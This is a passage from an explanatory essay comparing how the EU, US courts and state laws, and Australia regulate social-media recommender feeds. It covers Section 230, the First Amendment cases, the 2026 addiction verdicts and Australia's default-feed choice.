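The Commission replies that it is regulating design. Its officials stressed that the TikTok case was not about removing content, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Act makes platforms responsible "for the effects they can have on their users". This is a good but incomplete answer to the claim that the findings ban anyone's videos, because a recommender can also restrict speech by demoting it, and most people on TikTok find videos through the feed.

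The answer also works better for some remedies than for others. Disabling viewing time would apply to all videos, regardless of topic. Dispersion needs a list of sensitive themes, and someone has to decide what belongs on it. A video about recovering from an eating disorder might count as a video about body image and reach fewer of the people it was made for. The Commission's demand is therefore easier to defend on free speech grounds than the safeguard TikTok chose. If the Commission pushed TikTok to add political themes to the list, the accusation of censorship would be much stronger.

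In September 2026 the Commission proposed another law, the KIDS Act, which would bar platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this rule. The rule would be clearer than Articles 34 and 35, but the word "solely" makes it easy to satisfy. A platform could add a survey prediction to its formula, give it a tiny weight and leave the order of almost every child's feed unchanged.

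## Courts and feed-choice laws in the United States and Australia

The United States has no federal counterpart to the Digital Services Act, so Americans who think a recommender has harmed them usually have to sue. Their chances depend largely on whether courts treat ranking as publishing other people's posts, as the platform's own speech, or as product design. The distinction matters because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The First Amendment also limits the government's power over speech, including courts' power to award damages for it.

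| View of ranking | Section 230 | First Amendment | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publishing other people's posts | Shields the platform | Courts seldom need to reach it | Force v. Facebook (2019) |
| The platform's own speech | No shield | Protects the ranking, though not absolutely | Anderson v. TikTok (2024) |
| Product design | No shield | Little or no protection | Los Angeles verdict (2026) |

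The Supreme Court did not rule on the Section 230 question in Gonzalez v. Google (2023), a case about YouTube recommending Islamic State videos, because it resolved the case on other grounds.

### What Moody v. NetChoice left open

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how large platforms could remove or demote posts. Supporters of the laws believed platforms were suppressing conservative views. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged both laws. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had considered mainly feeds such as Facebook's, and not other services the laws might cover, such as direct messages.

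Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion still gave guidance about feeds, comparing a platform that selects and orders posts by its own standards to a newspaper editor. On this view, Facebook's decision to demote a post is expression, and Texas may not change the mix of posts just because it prefers a different balance.

Kagan limited this reasoning in a footnote, writing that the Court was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", without regard to independent content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, added that the First Amendment might apply differently to an algorithm that simply shows each person whatever it predicts they will like. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for three justices, doubted that the Court knew enough about how platforms rank posts to call the result expressive.

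Oddly, the footnote means that a company is likely to have better constitutional protection the more it builds its own views about content into its ranking. YouTube's demotion of borderline videos follows a human judgement about quality, so YouTube has a good claim that the demotion is speech. A company whose feed ranks only by predicted viewing time has a weaker claim, although someone there also chose that objective. Most large feeds use both kinds of ranking, so a court may have to examine the formula to decide how much of the feed is speech.

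### Anderson v. TikTok

Nylah Anderson was ten when she died after attempting the "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok had recommended a video of it on her For You page. Her mother sued, and a trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230.

In August 2024 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, relied on Moody to revive most of the case. The judges reasoned that if a platform's curation is its own expression, then a recommendation is TikTok's speech as well as the video maker's. Section 230 covers only information from others, so it doesn't protect TikTok's recommendation. The judges noted that their answer might have differed if Nylah had found the video by searching for it. They did not decide whether TikTok was liable, and TikTok could still raise a First Amendment defense.

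The platforms had argued in Moody that ranking was their speech, while TikTok argued in Anderson that it was being sued over someone else's. The two positions are compatible, because a newspaper that prints a reader's letter exercises its own judgement and also publishes another person's words. Congress passed Section 230 partly because a court had held an online service responsible for users' posts after it began moderating them. If every editorial choice turned a post into the platform's speech, Section 230 would no longer protect platforms in the situation Congress had in mind. The Third Circuit passes over this point too quickly. Its argument is stronger on the facts of the case, since sending a dangerous video to a ten-year-old who didn't ask for it goes well beyond hosting it.

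Other courts have disagreed with the Third Circuit. In M.P. v. Meta (2025), the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 barred a claim that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalise the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. Later that year, a New York appeals court dismissed claims against social media platforms by relatives of people killed in a racist shooting in Buffalo. The majority thought the platforms would win either way, which it called "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose", because Section 230 protects recommendations that are third-party content and the First Amendment protects those that are the platforms' own speech.

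To get past both defences, a plaintiff has to argue that the harm came from something other than speech. The plaintiffs' lawyers in the 2026 trials therefore concentrated on design.

### The Los Angeles verdict

Thousands of families, school districts and states have sued social media companies over harm to young people. In late 2023, two judges managing large groups of these cases differed on which claims concern product design and which concern publishing. In the federal cases, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Section 230 barred product-design claims about endless feeds and algorithms that promote addictive engagement, but not claims that the companies had failed to warn users. In the California state cases, Judge Carolyn Kuhl allowed a negligence claim about similar features because the plaintiffs alleged that these features hooked users regardless of which posts they saw.

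The first of the California cases to reach a jury concerned a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., who said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said that features including endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and recommendations had caused her compulsive use and worsened her depression. Snap and TikTok settled with her before the trial, leaving Meta and YouTube as defendants.

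K.G.M.'s lawyers used internal documents to show what the companies wanted. In emails from 2014 and 2015, Zuckerberg set goals of increasing time spent by double-digit percentages. A later document listed "milestones" for Instagram, with average daily use rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg testified that Meta had once set goals for time spent but had since changed its approach. The documents are good evidence that managers valued time spent, but they don't show how much weight it had in the formula that ranked K.G.M.'s feed.

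Meta's lawyers argued that K.G.M.'s difficulties came from her home life and had begun before she used social media. YouTube's lawyers argued that the platform was closer to television than to a social network. The cause of one person's depression is very hard to establish. An A/B test can estimate a feature's average effect on a large group, but nobody can observe how K.G.M. would have grown up without Instagram.

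On 25 March 2026 the jury found both companies liable. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and Meta had to pay 70% of the total, or $4.2 million. Meta takes in that much about every 11 minutes, on yearly revenue of about $200 billion. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) quoted a campaigner who said the verdict had ended the industry's "free rein to addict and harm children", which seems premature. The verdict matters because the case was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides estimate what the remaining claims are worth. If a thousand similar plaintiffs won the same amount, the total would be $6 billion.

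The court had told jurors not to hold the companies responsible for the content of the posts. This made the verdict easier to defend under Section 230, but it also limits what such cases can achieve. Someone whose feed filled up with weight-loss videos, as in the European Commission's case against TikTok, would find it hard to explain the injury without mentioning what the videos were about. Design is also hardest to separate from content in a recommender, because it chooses what comes next, unlike autoplay, which works the same way whatever the next video is.

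Meta and YouTube asked for a new trial or a judgment in their favour despite the verdict (*Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case*, 2026). The judge refused on 9 June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta appealed in July, and YouTube followed within days (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). The appeals allow higher courts to decide whether Kuhl's distinction between design and content is sound.

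### New Mexico and the second Los Angeles trial

One day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading people about how safe its services were for children. The state had sued under consumer protection law and did not have to prove how Instagram had affected one person's mind. A case about misleading statements also avoids part of the argument over ranking, because Section 230 doesn't cover what a company tells the public about itself.

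Jury selection for another Los Angeles trial began on 28 October 2026, with Meta and, for the first time, Snap as defendants (BNN Bloomberg's *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms*, 2026). It was the second trial of individual plaintiffs' claims that companies had deliberately made their platforms addictive, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta, Snap Face Major US Legal Test* (2026). The plaintiffs again blamed features such as endless scrolling (CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*).

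### "Addictive feeds" in California and New York

In 2024, California and New York passed laws that regulate recommender systems directly, without requiring proof of injury. Both define an addictive feed as, roughly, one that recommends, selects or prioritises users' posts based on information associated with the viewer or their device. Legislators therefore did not have to decide how much use counts as addiction, but a feed can meet the definition even if nobody uses it compulsively.

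Both laws make exceptions for content such as search results, private messages and posts from accounts the user has chosen to follow. The exception for followed accounts applies only if the platform doesn't order those posts using other information about the user. For example, an app may show a 15-year-old posts from the accounts she follows by date, but it needs a parent's consent to rank them by how likely she is to watch them. The laws therefore restrict the objective as well as the pool of posts.

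New York's SAFE for Kids Act bans addictive feeds for under-18s, and notifications about them between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent consents. The attorney general can seek up to $5,000 per violation. The Act takes effect 180 days after she finalises the rules for checking age and consent, which she proposed in September 2025.

California's SB 976 has the same basic ban. It also sets defaults that only a parent can change, including a non-personalised feed when a child opens the app, a limit of one hour a day on addictive feeds, and a private account. Until 2027, the ban applies only when a company actually knows that a user is a minor. After that, companies must take steps to find out, so adults may also have to confirm their age.

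NetChoice challenged the California law as a restriction on speech. At the end of 2024 a federal judge blocked its limits on notifications but let the feed provisions stand. He reasoned partly that a feed that merely follows a user's behaviour may not express anything, a question Moody had left open. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit largely agreed with the result. It also blocked a provision that would have hidden like counts by default, and found it too early to rule on the age checks. It held that whether a feed's algorithm is expressive depends on facts that differ between platforms, so NetChoice could not litigate the question on behalf of all its members.

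Meta, Google and TikTok filed separate suits that November. To win on this point, a company has to explain what its ranking expresses, which may require more detail about the formula than it has ever published. Arguing that the recommender, like an editor, expresses opinions helps a company against California, but it conflicts with the description that helps in an injury case, where the same recommender is presented as a neutral tool that passes on other people's posts.

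### Australia's choice of default feed

Australia plans to give the choice to users themselves. Prime Minister Albanese and Communications Minister Wells announced the plan in *My feed, My Way* on 8 September 2026, as part of a draft law called the Digital Duty of Care. Social media platforms would have to notify new and existing users and let them choose a default feed of either personalised recommendations or the friends and creators they follow. The choice would be for people over 16 because Australia has banned younger children from holding accounts on the largest platforms since December 2025.

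Parliament passed the law on 25 November 2026, by 36 votes to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). The government needed the Greens' votes in the Senate. In return, it gave people the right to sue platforms that breach the duty of care, and added an external complaints body, as Stan (2026) reports in *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*.

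The Greens also obtained higher penalties. The September draft set a maximum of A$109.2 million, and the final law sets it at the greater of that amount and 5% of worldwide turnover. The percentage is higher for companies with a turnover above A$2.184 billion, according to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026). A company with a turnover of A$100 billion could face a penalty of up to A$5 billion, though a court would decide the actual amount.

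The new choice won't appear in apps immediately because the broader duty has a 12-month transition and the minister must still make rules on which services must offer the choice and how the controls work. In the September draft, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), the minister's rule-making power covers "user empowerment tools", which let people manage how features such as recommenders work for them. Failing to provide a required tool would breach the duty of care.

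The rules will have to settle how platforms may order posts in the alternative feed. Hutchinson (2026), in *Australia moves to enable algorithm opt-outs*, describes the feed as chronological, but the government's announcement specifies only whose posts appear. Unless the rules require order by date, a platform could rank posts from the accounts someone follows by predicted viewing time, which would remove strangers' posts but still optimize the feed for engagement. California and New York prevent this through the definitions in their laws.

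The draft's definition of a recommender doesn't solve the problem. It covers any service that can use information associated with a user's account to select material to show that user. The list of accounts someone follows is such information, so the definition seems to include even a simple chronological feed of those accounts.

### Neither opt-in nor opt-out

Some reports, including Hutchinson's (2026) *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, described the plan as making algorithms opt-in. Safety campaigners and the Greens wanted that model, in which everyone would get a non-algorithmic feed unless they actively turned recommendations on. The draft fell short of it, according to The Nightly's *Social media laws*. The government avoided the label "opt-in" and called its plan a "neutral choice", FBC News reported.

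A choice is hard to keep neutral when people can ignore it. Suppose that of 100 users who get the notice, 20 choose recommendations, 10 choose a feed of the accounts they follow, and 70 close it without choosing. The share of users with the following feed is then 10% if the default is recommendations and 80% if the default is the following feed. The government's announcement doesn't specify the default, which could easily have more effect than the wording of the notice.

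Most experts would have preferred recommendations to be off by default but expected that to provoke a fierce backlash from the companies, according to *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (Pearlman, 2026). Rashina Hoda, a software engineering professor at Monash University, worried that many people would stay on the algorithmic feed out of inertia. She proposed an education campaign and an independent body to oversee the option. Ellese Ferdinands of the University of Sydney also preferred an opt-in model but was confident that many people would leave the algorithmic feed anyway. Few people use existing ranking controls, which supports Hoda's concern, but platforms generally keep those controls in side menus, and an on-screen notice is much harder to miss.

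Albanese defended the plan as giving people control, telling reporters, "If people want to doomscroll… that's up to them." This is a coherent reason for offering a choice, but it fits less well with the rest of the law, which treats some designs as harmful to children whatever they choose. For adults, the case for a neutral choice depends on the choice lasting. Wells said platforms would have to respect it, an issue Bits of Freedom had to take Meta to court over in the Netherlands.

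### The objections

Hutchinson notes that Meta and other platforms have repeatedly said that people claim to want a non-algorithmic feed but use it less when they get it. The 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram supports them, but less use doesn't show that people are worse off. Ferdinands told Pearlman that people who opt out will be less addicted and spend less time in the app, which she counted as a benefit. People who choose a following feed may like it better than the experiment's participants did, since the participants didn't choose it. Australia could find out by having platforms report how many users choose the feed and how many switch back.

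The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the law "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. The American ambassador, David Brat, warned that vague definitions of harm and high penalties would push platforms to censor lawful speech. These objections have some force against the broader duty, because the draft let the minister add new categories of harmful material. But they are weak against the feed choice, which removes no posts and lets anyone who wants the recommender keep it. Among speakers, the feed choice would probably most hurt those with few followers, who depend on recommendations to find an audience.

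UTS (2026), by contrast, criticised the draft as too narrow. The draft defined safety in terms of harmful content and conduct, so it would probably not cover risks to elections or media freedom, which the European law covers.

### Liability compared with choice

Lawsuits and feed choice affect different parts of a recommender. Damages hold a company responsible for past harm and give it a reason to change the objective for everyone, including people who never change a setting. But they don't specify a better objective. After the Los Angeles verdict, Meta could reduce the weight on viewing time for teenagers, or it could keep the formula, add warnings and settle the remaining cases. Liability also requires an injury that a court recognises, so people whose feed made them slightly more hostile to the opposing political party would each have a weak case, even if the feed affected millions.

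People can choose a different feed without proving harm, and the choice can help them long before a trial would have ended. However, the recommender's objective stays the same for everyone who keeps using it. The pressure to improve that objective could even weaken if the people who dislike the recommender most are the first to leave. If many people left, the pressure would grow because the company would lose advertising revenue.

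Lawsuits and feed-choice laws also differ in what outsiders can learn. K.G.M.'s lawyers could show a jury internal company goals and question Zuckerberg about them under oath. A user who switches feeds learns only how the other feed looks. Australia's draft partly made up for this with yearly risk assessments that the regulator could demand within 30 days and a scheme to give approved researchers data. Platforms would also have to assess any change that could add new risks before making it, so the regulator could compare what a company had expected from a new set of weights with what happened.
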